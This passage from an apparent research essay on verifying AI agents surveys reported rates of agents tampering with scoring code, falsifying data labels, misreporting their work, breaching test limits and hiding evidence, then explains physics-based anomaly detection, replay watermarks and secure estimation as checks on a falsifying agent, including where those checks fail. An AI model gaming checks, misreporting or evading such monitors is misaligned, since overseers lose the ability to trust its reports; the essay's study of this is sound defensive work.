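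This auditor flagged at least one edit in 84.6% of iterations for a system called ADAS, 73.6% for HyperAgents, 63.1% for DGM and 18.3% for AFlow. The figure was 29.6% for ScientistOne, an automated research system that changes its workspace but does not evolve its own harness.

These rates are probably less alarming than they look. The false-flag rate applies to single edits, and one iteration can contain many. If an iteration held ten harmless edits, each with an independent 6.3% chance of a false flag, about 48% of clean iterations would be flagged. Ordinary edits may be falsely flagged less often, because the harmless edits in the test set closely resembled tampering. Edits were also flagged whether or not they raised the score, and many of the flagged edits did not touch a measurement. In HyperAgents, 59% of them affected evaluation code, but in ADAS the largest share, 42%, affected the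 code that runs the agent. The audit gives good reason to think that tampering is common in such systems, but I would not put much weight on the exact percentages.

The finding about inheritance is more important than the rates. Cheating on one task makes one result wrong, but when an agent alters the scoring code, every version descended from it can inherit the alteration, and all their results may be wrong in the same way. Selection can make this worse, because a version that inflates its own score is more likely to become the parent of the next one. In HyperAgents and DGM, flagged edits from the first ten iterations were still active after 80 to 100 iterations, and the final best agents carried an average of 5.2 and 3.5 of them, respectively. Someone who inspected only the latest change would find nothing wrong, even though the scores had been unreliable for dozens of iterations.

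### False reports and false data

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares two of the company's models on coding tasks chosen to provoke false reports, such as claims of actions or checks the model never performed. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, misrepresented its work about four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When a task needed a search tool that wasn't available, Sol failed to say so ten times as often as Astra.

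Anthropic's models also appear to have improved. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), the model's system card lists a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of code, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6.

False reports also occur in ordinary work. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how the research group Transluce checked real coding sessions for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the processes for monitoring and reviewing their work. Transluce found high rates of both, and nearly 2% of the sessions contained flagrant or highly consequential cases.

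False data is harder to detect than a false report, because the verifier may have no other evidence to check it against. In a test that Apollo Research ran for OpenAI's system card, models assisted with a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a human or withheld a correction. A researcher using those labels would have had to redo some of the labelling to discover the problem.

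These improvements from one model to the next are large, but Apollo does not regard them as strong evidence about Astra. In 50.6% of samples at the highest effort setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently when it does not suspect one.

### Rates for individual models

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the broadest comparison between models, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The tasks require a model to find a hidden string in a simulated network by hacking within stated limits. Another language model read the records and flagged runs in which the model had gone outside those limits. All five models tried to go outside them in some runs, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the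 rates. These rates are lower bounds on attempts. AISI's staff also review transcripts by hand so that successful cheating does not inflate its published capability results.

The table adds rates from other tests. The figures for impossible coding problems come from *Reward Hacking*'s summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Published | Behaviour and setting | Rates by model | Source |
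|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Cheating on impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6: 45.0%; Claude Mythos Preview: 37.5% | *Reward Hacking* |
| June 2026 | Retrieving a known solution, as a share of successful software fixes | Claude Opus 4.8 Max: 63% | Rogero |
| June 2026 | Dishonest summaries of code | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 65.2%; Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: 4.6% | Digital Applied |
| July 2026 | Attempted cheating in AISI's cyber tests | GPT-5.4: 14.1%; GPT-5.5: 11.4%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.6%; Claude Opus 4.7: 9.1%; Claude Mythos Preview: 7.8% | The Decoder |
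| September 2026 | Attacking an off-limits system during very hard cyber tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 55.4%; GPT-6 Astra: 0% | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | Falsifying data labels in simulated research | GPT-5.6 Sol: 36%; GPT-6 Astra: 0.17% | OpenAI |

Rates from different rows are not comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, has rates of 12.6%, 36% and 55.4%, and the last comes from tasks that OpenAI selected for their difficulty and ran without its usual safeguards. Most of the table concerns shortcuts to an answer, and only the row on data labels clearly describes falsified evidence.

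It isn't clear whether more capable models cheat more. AISI found no such trend. Rogero describes one study in which cheating generally rose with capability except among GPT models, another in which it rose except among Claude models, and a third in which it fell.

Cheating can make a result almost impossible to interpret even when evaluators detect it. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, estimates how long a software task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested on its standard setup. Counting those attempts as failures gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. (OpenAI had the right to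 approve the post before publication, though METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

### Training pressure, misread instructions or intent to deceive

People disagree about why agents do this, and the explanations predict different behaviour. If training pressure is the cause, the agent repeats whatever earned reward before. Cheating should then depend on how developers trained the model, appear mostly where honest work is difficult, and continue to some extent even when the instructions forbid it. The Meta experiment recorded this process as it happened. AISI also attributes much of the variation between models to training methods. In a study that Rogero describes, OpenAI and Apollo Research gave o3 conflicting information about what people wanted and what the grading program rewarded. o3 favoured what the grader rewarded, and did so more as training went on.

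If agents cheat because they misread their instructions, clear rules should remove most of the cheating, and the agents should be open about what they did. There is good evidence that misreading explains some cases. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that the evaluators had not told models to avoid looking up Cybench answers, or told them that CVE-Bench required using the specified flaw, so some of the "cheating" may have been a fair reading of the task. OpenAI's system card reports a similar result from a simulated cyber exercise that AISI ran on GPT-6 Astra. The model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they excluded it more explicitly.

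But clear rules do not always work. On the impossible coding problems, a prompt against hacking reduced the hacking rate from 37.5% to 20.0% for Claude Mythos Preview, but only from 45.0% to 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. In a test of computer use, Opus 4.6 cheated more often with such a prompt (31.6%) than without it (24.0%). AISI also observed models considering whether an action would count as cheating and then taking it.

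Intent to deceive should show up as concealment, especially when the agent expects nobody to check. METR writes that the incidents OpenAI shared with it included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour. Astra's repeated false claims about the data labels also suggest intent to deceive. Other apparent signs of concealment are weaker evidence. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models called it wrong less than half the time, but this may partly reflect genuine misunderstanding. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, but that model decides how much reasoning to write.

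Training pressure seems to explain most of these cases, and unclear instructions explain many of the others. Only a few cases show evidence of intent, although the explanations can overlap. Rogero cites research in which developers penalised a model during training for reasoning openly about cheating, and the model learned to hide the reasoning while it continued to cheat. METR finds it reassuring that current misbehaviour is fairly overt, but says it could become more worried if future models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

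If an agent tampers out of a habit from training, regardless of who is watching, a verifier can use random inspections to get a fair estimate of how often it happens. But an agent that intends to deceive can behave well whenever an inspection seems likely, so random inspections would underestimate its tampering.

### Agents that control physical equipment

All these tests took place in software, and many used impossible tasks or switched off safeguards. The closest to a forecast for everyday use is OpenAI's simulation of its staff's coding work. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks, had each model write a new final turn, and used a language model to simulate the tools' responses. A monitor flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%) for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. At Astra's rate, a company running 10,000 such tasks a day would get about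 six flagged runs a day. OpenAI's four published examples involve credentials, permissions and a weakened safeguard, and none involves a falsified reading. The monitor relied on the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI says is less revealing in Astra than in its predecessor.

During one of AISI's cyber tests, a model's actions reached a real system, the code-sharing platform GitHub. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the usual safeguards. It reported no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

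These figures are not enough to estimate the probability that an agent running a pump would falsify its pressure reading. A real plant has staff who may notice a problem, and it gives an agent fewer chances to learn by trial and error than a training environment does. But these rates count only the cases that evaluators detected, and a plant's staff may find it harder to establish what really happened than an evaluator who wrote the test. The probability also depends heavily on what the agent can change. An agent that maintains the plant's logging software could falsify the record by editing a file, which agents have already done in tests.

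## First view: compare the readings with how the process must behave

An agent that edits a plant's logging software can change a pressure reading with one line of code, but the edit doesn't affect the rest of the plant. If a pump has stopped, the flow in the pipe drops to zero, the tank at the other end stops filling and the motor draws no current. To make the pump appear to be running, the agent has to falsify those readings as well, each by the right amount and at the right time.

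The best argument for checking readings against the physics of the process is that false readings, to pass, must be consistent with one another, with the controller's commands, and with the laws that govern water, heat or electricity. An attacker can choose the numbers but can't change how fast a tank of a given width fills at a given flow. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) gives the basic example of an intake valve. If the controller has opened the valve, the water level should rise, and if it doesn't, there may be a problem with the controller, the valve or the sensor. The comparison therefore tests whether the equipment carried out a command, which is what an action verifier has to establish.

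Ordinary security software can miss this kind of falsification. It monitors networks and computers, so it may not notice someone interfering with the sensor itself, for instance with sound or electromagnetic signals (Ahmed and Zhou, 2020, *Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security*). It also cannot recognise a false value in a correctly formatted message (Tadj, 2026, *Stealthy Sensor Attacks on IoT-Enabled Model Predictive Control of Perishable-Goods Production*). Cryptography would protect readings in transit, but plants keep equipment for 15 to 20 years, and much of it has little computing power to spare (Ahmed and Zhou, 2020). A physics check can often use the sensors a plant already has.

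### From a model to an alarm

Engineers begin with a model of the process. For a water tank they can derive one from the fact that the volume changes by whatever flows in minus whatever flows out. In steps of one second,

*h*(*k*+1) = *h*(*k*) + (*Q*in(*k*) − *Q*out(*k*)) / *A*,

where *h* is the water level, *Q*in and *Q*out are the flows in cubic metres per second, and *A* is the cross-section of the tank. An open valve or a running pump moves a roughly constant amount of water, so the controller's commands determine the flows, and the design documents supply most of the rest.

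Many processes are harder to specify by hand, so engineers fit a model to records of normal operation. An autoregressive model predicts the next reading from only the last few readings. A state-space model also uses the commands and continuously estimates the process's state, including quantities that no sensor measures. A purely autoregressive model can therefore miss falsified readings that a state-space model could catch. If a valve opens but the level reading stays the same, the autoregressive model can't detect the mismatch because it doesn't include the valve.

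At every step *k*, software subtracts the predicted reading *ŷ*(*k*) from the actual reading *y*(*k*) to get the residual *r*(*k*). The residual is rarely zero, because sensors are noisy and no model is perfect, so the software uses a statistical test to check whether it is too large.

A stateless test judges each residual alone and raises an alarm when |*r*(*k*)| reaches a threshold. A stateful test also takes earlier residuals into account. A common one is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which starts at *S*(0) = 0 and follows the rule

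*S*(*k*+1) = max(0, *S*(*k*) + |*r*(*k*)| − *d*).

It raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold, then resets *S* to zero. Engineers set the allowance *d* slightly above the average size of the residual in normal operation. *S* then tends to fall back to zero when there is only noise, but a small, persistent discrepancy keeps adding to it.

In an invented example, a tank with a cross-section of 1.5 square metres fills at 0.003 cubic metres a second with its outlet closed, so its level should rise by 0.003 / 1.5 = 0.002 metres each second. Someone has frozen the level reading. Each second, the model adds 0.002 to the last reading to predict the next, but the reading doesn't change, so the residual is always 0.002 in size. With *d* = 0.0005, the sum grows by 0.0015 a second. It equals the threshold of 0.045 after 30 seconds and triggers the alarm in the 31st, when the water has risen about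 6 centimetres. A stateless test with a threshold of 0.005 never raises an alarm, however long the tank fills. A threshold below 0.002 would catch the frozen reading, but every two-millimetre ripple would then cause a false alarm.

The example assumes that each prediction starts from the latest reading. If the model started from the last trusted level and ignored all later readings, the gap would grow by 2 millimetres a second, and even the stateless test would raise an alarm in the third second. But an uncorrected model drifts. A 1% error in the inflow would put it 7 centimetres out after an hour. Engineers therefore keep correcting the model with new readings, usually using a Kalman filter, which combines the prediction and the reading and gives more weight to whichever is less noisy. This keeps the model close to the real process, but it also lets false readings into the model.

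### Comparing detectors by the harm they allow

Urbina and colleagues first reviewed more than 40 earlier studies from control engineering, power systems and computer security. The great majority used stateless tests. Control and power researchers mostly used state-space models or a simpler static version of them, while security researchers used a variety of models, several of which were hard to reproduce. Nobody had compared the methods on common terms, and no study had tested its method all three ways: in simulation, on a physical testbed and on data from a working plant.

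Their own testbed was a room-sized water treatment plant with six stages and twelve controllers, half of them backups. One stage adds acid to control the water's pH, and a pH below 5 would damage the filter membranes and pipes. When the team falsified the pH reading so that the controller kept adding acid, both kinds of test raised an alarm. In another attack, the acid pump kept running while reporting that it was off, and only the stateful test detected this. The stateful test also easily caught several random attacks.

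Urbina and colleagues argue that a detection rate of 100% is not conclusive, because nobody had designed the detected attacks with the detector in mind. They therefore assume an attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold, and who always stays below the threshold. Every detector then has a detection rate of zero, so the rate is useless for comparing them. Detectors still differ in how far the attacker can push the process in a given time without causing an alarm. Urbina and colleagues plot this deviation against the average time between false alarms, and the better detector allows less deviation for the same frequency of false alarms.

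They measure the time between false alarms because a false-alarm rate that sounds low can still mean many false alarms. At a rate of 0.1%, a test that runs once a second would produce about 86 false alarms a day.

In the invented tank, the choice of test affects how much harm an attack can do. Under the stateless test, the gap between the false reading and the true level can grow by almost 5 millimetres a second, or nearly 30 centimetres in a minute. Under CUSUM, the gap can't exceed the threshold of 4.5 centimetres plus half a millimetre for each second that passes, or 7.5 centimetres after a minute. An attack can go undetected under either test, but CUSUM makes it much slower, which gives staff more time to notice the problem by other means.

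The team found the same pattern in the testbed's real tank, where a gap of 0.3 metres between the actual and reported levels was enough to cause a spill. They measured the effect of 20 undetected attacks of about 40 minutes each, and counted false alarms over eight hours of normal operation. With the stateless test, an attacker could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was low enough to cause many false alarms. The stateful test prevented a spill at a setting that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes on average. The team considers that tolerable, but it means eight or nine false alarms a day from a single tank. The rate is also a rough estimate, because eight hours would include only about three false alarms.

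The quality of the model also mattered. The acid stage responds in a complicated, delayed way, so the team compared a linear model with two nonlinear ones. An undetected attacker needed more than five minutes to bring the pH below 5 with the more detailed nonlinear model, but less than three with the other two. None of the models could prevent this drop indefinitely.

The team also recorded more than 200 gigabytes of network traffic at a working American water facility with over 100 controllers. They could not attack the facility, so they calculated how far an undetected attacker could have altered the recorded signals in ten minutes. The stateful test again allowed a smaller deviation. Combining closely correlated signals in one model reduced the possible deviation further, as long as the attacker controlled only one of them. The team found 4,310 pairs of signals with a highly significant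 correlation, which supports the basic argument that a falsifier has to match many readings at once. But 91.5% of the recorded signals were constant and only 3.2% varied continuously. If a quantity never changes, this kind of test can't detect that its reading has been frozen. The rotor speeds at Natanz presented the same difficulty.

Simulating a power grid made it possible to test attacks that would have damaged real equipment. State-space models limited the harm about ten times better than autoregressive ones. The stateful test was better here too, except at thresholds so low that false alarms came every few seconds. One common type of controller, which keeps increasing its correction for as long as an error lasts, eventually cancelled the effect of a compromised actuator, although the disturbance could be large in the meantime. It didn't protect against falsified sensors, because it was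 then correcting an error that didn't exist.

This finding is fairly solid because the stateful test was better in all three settings, although the attacks on the water facility's signals were only calculations. Urbina and colleagues also point out that no choice of test can help if an attacker controls all the sensors and actuators, because the readings can then match the model's predictions exactly while the process moves to any unsafe state.

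### Replay and watermarks

In a replay attack, the attacker records real readings and later plays them back in place of the current ones. Sinopoli, in *TRUST Security Seminar*, compares this to intruders replaying a security camera's recorded video. Because the recorded readings came from the real process, they are consistent with its physics and with one another. *A practical physical watermarking approach to detect replay attacks* (2022) notes that the attacker needs no model of the plant. In steady state, the recorded readings are statistically identical to the true ones. Stuxnet relied on this when it replayed a 21-second recording.

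The frozen reading in the invented tank was easy to catch because the level should have been rising. Suppose instead that the tank is in steady state, with inflow equal to outflow and the level fluctuating slightly around its target. An attacker could then open a drain and replay yesterday's readings, which would look just like normal readings for today.

The survey by Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, gives the exact condition for a linear process with a Kalman filter. When the replay begins, the filter's estimate may not match the recording. Each new reading pulls the estimate towards the recording, and the changed estimate alters the controller's next command. Together these effects multiply the gap at every step by the matrix

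(*A* + *BL*)(*I* − *KC*).

Here *A* describes how the process evolves by itself (no longer the tank's cross-section), *B* how commands affect it, *L* how the controller chooses commands, *C* which quantities the sensors measure, and *K* how strongly the filter corrects itself; *I* is the identity matrix. If repeated multiplication by this matrix shrinks any gap toward zero, the detection rate during a replay falls to the false-alarm rate of normal operation. A plant can therefore be vulnerable to replay because its filter and controller work smoothly. If the matrix makes the gap grow instead, the detection rate approaches 100%.

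Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a solution in 2009. The controller adds a small random signal, now called a watermark, to each command:

*u*(*k*) = *u*₀(*k*) + *w*(*k*),

where *u*₀ is the command it would otherwise have sent and *w* is the watermark, with an average of zero. In the tank, a variable-speed pump might run slightly faster or slower at random. The level should then show tiny matching changes. A recording shows the effects of an old watermark, so it doesn't match the current one.

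The watermark makes control worse, because *u*₀ was already the best command. The theory measures this with a cost *J*, a weighted average of squared deviations from the target and squared control effort. For a process with one actuator and one measured quantity, the result that Liu and colleagues give reduces to

*J*′ = *J* + (*v* + *b*²*s*)*q*.

Here *q* is the variance of the watermark, *b* is the effect of a command on the process, *v* is the weight on control effort, and *s* is the cost of the deviations that a disturbance causes. The extra cost is therefore proportional to the variance of the watermark.

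The evidence against a replay is also proportional to that variance. Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026) derive an approximation for the residual during a replay in *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*. In the simplest case, it is the ordinary residual plus *b*(*w*′ − *w*), where *w*′ is the old watermark and *w* the current one. If the ordinary residual has variance *σ*², the variance rises to *σ*² + 2*b*²*q*. The factor of 2 arises because the recording contains the response to the old watermark and lacks the response to the current one.

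If the watermark's effect has a tenth of the variance of the noise, the residual's variance is 20% higher during a replay. A test that used only this increase would need about 450 independent readings for it to reach three standard errors. That takes seven and a half minutes at one reading a second, but 45 hours at one reading every six minutes. A stronger watermark would shorten the wait but disturb the process more.

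The watermark can substantially reduce control performance. In a worked example in *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (2016), it raised the control cost, a mathematical penalty, by 40%. It also kept the evidence of a replay above a fixed minimum, when that evidence would otherwise have faded to zero. Liu and colleagues describe a method that learns the process while it runs, and in one simulation it exposed a replay with the increase in control cost limited to 10%. These percentages don't translate directly into money or lost output. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) still describes the same compromise, where an engineer limits the loss of performance and looks for the watermark that gives the best chance of detection within that limit.

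Several designs try to reduce the watermark's effect on control. One adds the watermark only periodically. Another, which Liu and colleagues call multiplicative, watermarks the sensor readings instead of the commands. A filter at each sensor encodes the reading, a matching filter at the controller decodes it, and both switch to new secret settings from time to time, so a recording made under old settings will generally decode wrongly. This doesn't affect control while the two filters stay synchronized, but it protects the reading only after it has been encoded, so it can't expose tampering with the sensor itself.

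Much of the theory assumes that the process is linear, but *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) studies nonlinear systems. Parameshwaran and colleagues (2026) also go beyond the linear case, applying watermarks to a simulated robot arm that uses a camera to reach a target while avoiding a moving human arm. The attacker replaces the live images with recorded ones. A neural network trained on normal runs uses the current image and the watermarked commands to predict a short numerical summary of the next few images, and a form of CUSUM adds up the residuals. A second trained program varies the strength of the watermark, an idea taken from *DynaMark* (2025), which did this for machine tools.

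Adding a watermark increased the number of replays the detector found from 0 to 29 out of 30, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds. The detector also raised false alarms in 6 of 30 normal runs with the watermark, compared with none without it. With so few runs, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 37%. In a separate test, the alarm triggered an automatic stop. The robot came within 3 centimetres of the human arm in 20 of 30 replays without the stop and in none with it. The stop relied on the robot's own measurements of its position and speed, which Parameshwaran and colleagues assume the attacker can't falsify.

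They also assume that the attacker can't observe the watermark. Meeting that assumption would take special care if the suspected falsifier were an AI agent that sends the commands itself. Someone would have to add the watermark after the agent outputs the commands, at a point the agent couldn't read, and keep any record of it from the agent.

### False readings that look normal

In an October 2026 study, Tadj tested physics-based detection in a simulated food plant. The controller receives an inventory count, an energy reading and an index of spoilage, and adjusts production and energy use to follow changing targets. A Kalman filter already combines the readings with a model of the plant, so the detector applies a CUSUM test to the filter's residuals. When the test flags a sensor, the software stops using it and recalculates the plant's state without it from the estimated start of the attack.

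The table gives results from 100 simulated ten-hour runs for each case. The cost is a penalty for missing the plant's targets and for control effort.

| Falsification | Sensors | Runs in which the detector raised an alarm | Extra cost without the defence | Extra cost with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy meter reads too low | Accurate | 89% | 71% | 9% |
| Energy meter drifts slowly | Accurate | 15% | 37% | 34% |
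| Replay of all readings | Accurate | 100% | 128% | 3% |
| Energy meter reads too low | Noisy, infrequent | 10% | 33% | 32% |
| Energy meter drifts slowly | Noisy, infrequent | 7% | 14% | 13% |
| Replay of all readings | Noisy, infrequent | 100% | 33% | 17% |

The detector found every replay without the help of a watermark because the plant was not in steady state, as the theory assumes. Its targets kept changing, so old readings soon stopped matching what the plant should have been doing. When Tadj shifted the recorded readings to follow the current targets, the replay escaped detection if the sensors were noisy, but it also lost most of its harmful effect. A plant that often changes what it produces may therefore need a watermark less than one that runs at a constant rate for months.

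A meter that reads too low by a fixed amount is harder to catch because the filter soon adjusts its estimate to account for most of the error. The first false reading causes a large residual, but after the adjustment, an error of one unit leaves an average residual of only 0.066 standard deviations for the energy meter and 0.011 for the inventory count. If the detector doesn't catch the error during the brief adjustment, it will probably miss it. It caught false inventory counts in 29% of runs.

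Simpler alarms can fail in an automated plant because the controller reacts to the false readings. Many plants check whether a reading is within its usual range. In Tadj's tests, such a check detected false energy readings in 92% of runs when the controller did not react to them, but in only 14% when it did. The controller responded to the low reading by supplying more energy, which brought the false reading back towards its target while the true energy level rose too high. A detector that compares each reading with a prediction can still detect that the change doesn't fit the commands.

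Tadj then tested the idea on data from HAI, an industrial testbed in which a simulator connects a real boiler, turbine and water treatment process. The data include 34 attacks on the boiler that altered targets or valve commands. In 16 of them, the attacker also froze a sensor's reading to hide the effect, much as in the invented tank. The detector used a linear model, fitted only to normal operation, to predict 22 signals one second ahead. It found 32 of the attacks, including 15 of the 16 with a frozen sensor, with a median delay of six seconds. A range check found 21, and a neural network trained to reconstruct normal stretches of data found 27.

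These attacks were on real equipment, so they are stronger evidence than the simulations. The scoring was lenient, though, because an alarm that was already on when an attack began counted as a detection. When Tadj required the alarm to start during the attack or within a minute of its end, the detector found 27 of the 34 attacks. The attacks interfered with targets and commands as well as readings, and nobody had designed them to evade this detector.

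One of the two missed attacks was nearly caught, but no model of the process could have caught the other. The attacker changed the target pressure and hid the change from the operator. The boiler then moved to the new pressure exactly as it would have for a legitimate order, so every reading was physically consistent. To catch this attack, a verifier would have had to compare the target with what the operators had authorised. An AI agent that misunderstands or ignores its instructions could also move a process to an unauthorised target, without falsifying any readings.

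### False alarms and model error

Attacks are rare, so even a good detector may produce mostly false alarms. Tadj gives the arithmetic for a detector that catches 89% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal runs. If one run in a hundred contains an attack, only about 47% of the alarms are real. If one run in a thousand does, the figure drops to about 8%. Staff who investigate a dozen alarms and find one attack may start to ignore the alarms.

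How much a false alarm matters depends on the response to it. In the simulated food plant, a false alarm only removed one sensor, which raised costs by 1 to 4% with accurate sensors and by 5 to 13% with noisy ones. An undetected false energy reading cost far more, so it made sense to accept more alarms. Lowering the threshold raised the share of normal runs with a false alarm from about 1.5% to 5%, but it also raised the detection rate for false inventory counts from 29% to 53%. Removed sensors stayed out of use, however, so over months false alarms would eventually remove them all unless someone checked and restored them. Stopping a chemical plant or a power station costs much more than ignoring one meter. Urbina and colleagues therefore argue that engineers should also make sure that an automatic response to a false alarm can't create a danger.

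Model error is probably the more serious objection, since the argument from physical law holds only if the engineers have described the law correctly for their plant. Pumps wear, pipes clog and sensors age. When Tadj gave the simulated plant random errors of about 10% in its parameters but kept the original thresholds, 6% of normal runs caused a false alarm, and this rose to 41% with errors of 20%. Setting new thresholds for each altered plant brought false alarms back down, but the detector then missed more of the false energy readings. It detected them in 84% of runs with an exact model, 58% with errors of 10% and 24% with errors of 20%. It still detected 99% of replays, although the defence prevented less of the damage because it relied on a poorer model.

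CUSUM's long memory becomes a disadvantage when the model is wrong, because the sum can't distinguish a persistent false reading from a persistent modelling error. In the food plant, a test that averaged squared residuals over a limited number of recent readings lost power more slowly. Tadj used a test of this type on the HAI data as well, where the residuals of the real boiler came in bursts. CUSUM with the allowance from the simulation would have kept its alarm on for 51% of the attack-free time. So the advantage of stateful tests that Urbina and colleagues found is real, but the amount of memory has to suit the quality of the model. (An attacker who knows the detector can exploit a short memory, which pulls the choice in the other direction.)

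The low rate of false alarms on HAI is encouraging, but the reported 0.24 a day comes from a single false alarm in a few days of recordings. A plant that runs all year goes through seasons, maintenance and equipment changes that such a short test can't include.

Another approach is to derive the threshold mathematically. Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2025), in *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems*, present a detector for linear processes that needs only an upper limit on the noise, not its exact distribution. They prove that it seldom raises false alarms under certain conditions, one of which is that the attacker acts intermittently, and that it seldom misses attacks above a minimum strength. In simulations it performed about as well as an optimal CUSUM test. The proofs depend less on guesses about noise, but they still require an accurate description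 of how the process and its controller behave.

Engineers can correct a model by refitting it to recent data, but only if those data are accurate. The learning method that Liu and colleagues describe assumes no attack takes place while it learns, and Tadj set all thresholds on attack-free runs. If an AI agent had falsified a pressure reading since its first day at a plant, a model fitted to the plant's records would treat the false reading as normal. Equations derived from a tank's dimensions are safer in this respect, because the agent had no part in producing them.

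## Second view: keep enough measurements out of the agent's reach

A level sensor that the agent can't touch has the same advantage as equations the agent had no part in producing, and it makes verification much easier. A physics-based check needs an accurate model, a suitable threshold and staff who will tolerate false alarms, and even then it only infers that a reading is wrong. A verifier that is certain to receive an unfalsified reading of the level can simply use it. This also works where no physical law applies. In the backup example, a second machine can check the restored database by opening it, without a theory of how databases behave.

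It is hard to be certain which measurements are out of the agent's reach. Engineers face a similar problem when they suspect that an intruder controls some of a plant's sensors but don't know which ones. Control theorists have worked out how many untampered readings are enough in that case.

### How many false readings a plant can tolerate

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, study a process with *p* sensors, of which an attacker controls at most *q*:

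*x*(*k*+1) = *Ax*(*k*),

*y*(*k*) = *Cx*(*k*) + *e*(*k*).

Here *x* is the true state, *y* is the list of *p* readings, and *A* and *C* again describe how the process evolves and what the sensors measure. The falsification is *e*. It is always zero for an honest sensor, but for a sensor under the attacker's control it can be any number and can change at every step. The attacker keeps the same sensors throughout. The verifier knows *A* and *C* but not which sensors are false. (Known commands would not change the results, so the equations leave them out.)

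The verifier tries to recover the exact state from several rounds of readings. Its success depends on how many sensors respond to a difference between two states. For a difference *z*, let *s*(*z*) be the number of sensors whose honest readings would differ in at least one round. Fawzi and colleagues prove that the verifier can always recover the state if, and only if,

*s*(*z*) > 2*q* for every *z* other than zero.

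To see where the 2*q* comes from, suppose two states differ in only 2*q* readings. If the process is in the first state, the attacker can change *q* of those readings to match the second. If it is in the second state, the attacker can change the other *q* to match the first. The verifier receives the same readings in both cases, so no method can tell them apart. If more than 2*q* readings differ, at least *q* + 1 honest sensors contradict the wrong state, which is more sensors than the attacker controls.

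Five identical sensors measure the water level in a tank, and at most two of them are false. Any change in the level changes all five readings, so *s*(*z*) is 5, which is more than 2*q* = 4. If the water is 3 metres deep and both false sensors read 2 metres, the verifier receives 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2. It can rule out a level of 2 metres, because three sensors would then have to be false. If three sensors were false and read 2 metres, the verifier would receive 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, the same readings as if the level were 2 metres and two false sensors read 3. Any method that gets one of these cases right gets the other wrong. Four sensors, two of them false, can produce the same problem, because readings of 3, 3, 2 and 2 fit both levels equally well.

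Since *s*(*z*) can't exceed the number of sensors, no method that works from the readings alone can guarantee the right answer once half of them may be false. Outside knowledge can help. Fawzi and colleagues mention that a verifier could rule out some states in advance. For example, an engineer who knows that nobody has drained the tank could reject a reading that shows a sudden drop of a metre.

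For almost every choice of *A* and *C*, a plant can tolerate the maximum number of false sensors, which is the largest whole number below *p*/2. Real plants can be exceptions, because engineers don't choose the numbers in the two matrices arbitrarily. For example, if only one of a plant's 40 sensors responds to the level in an isolated storage tank, then *s*(*z*) is 1 for that level and the plant can't tolerate a single false reading of it. For a state made up of *n* quantities, readings after the first *n* rounds never increase the number of false sensors that the verifier can tolerate.

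The calculations are also demanding. The obvious way to find out how many false sensors a plant tolerates is to check every subset of its sensors, which for 40 sensors means about a trillion cases. Recovering the state is similar, because the verifier has to search for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the measurements it received. Fawzi and colleagues offer a much faster method that minimises the total size of the discrepancies, but it works only under a stricter condition. Their equations also leave out measurement noise. Real sensors always disagree slightly, so a small falsification may go unnoticed.

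An action verifier often needs less than the theorem requires, because it can withhold its verdict. If it only has to detect that some reading is false, *s*(*z*) > *q* is enough. Even when four of the five sensors are false, the fifth sensor's reading conflicts with theirs. But the verifier can't tell which readings are false, so an agent that can falsify one sensor can prevent a verdict at any time.

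The majority rule is also meant for cases where the verifier doesn't know which sensors are false. If the verifier knows that one sensor is beyond the agent's reach, it can ignore the other four. Protecting that sensor well may therefore be more useful than adding several that the agent might be able to reach.

### Sensors that fail together

Counting sensors makes sense only if taking over one doesn't make it easier to take over the next. Suppose an intruder has a 1% chance of taking over each of five sensors, independently. The chance of taking over at least three is then about 1 in 100,000. Now suppose all five accept the same maintenance password, and the intruder has a 0.1% chance of stealing it. The chance of taking over a majority rises to about 1 in 1,000, and adding ten more sensors with the same password would hardly reduce it.

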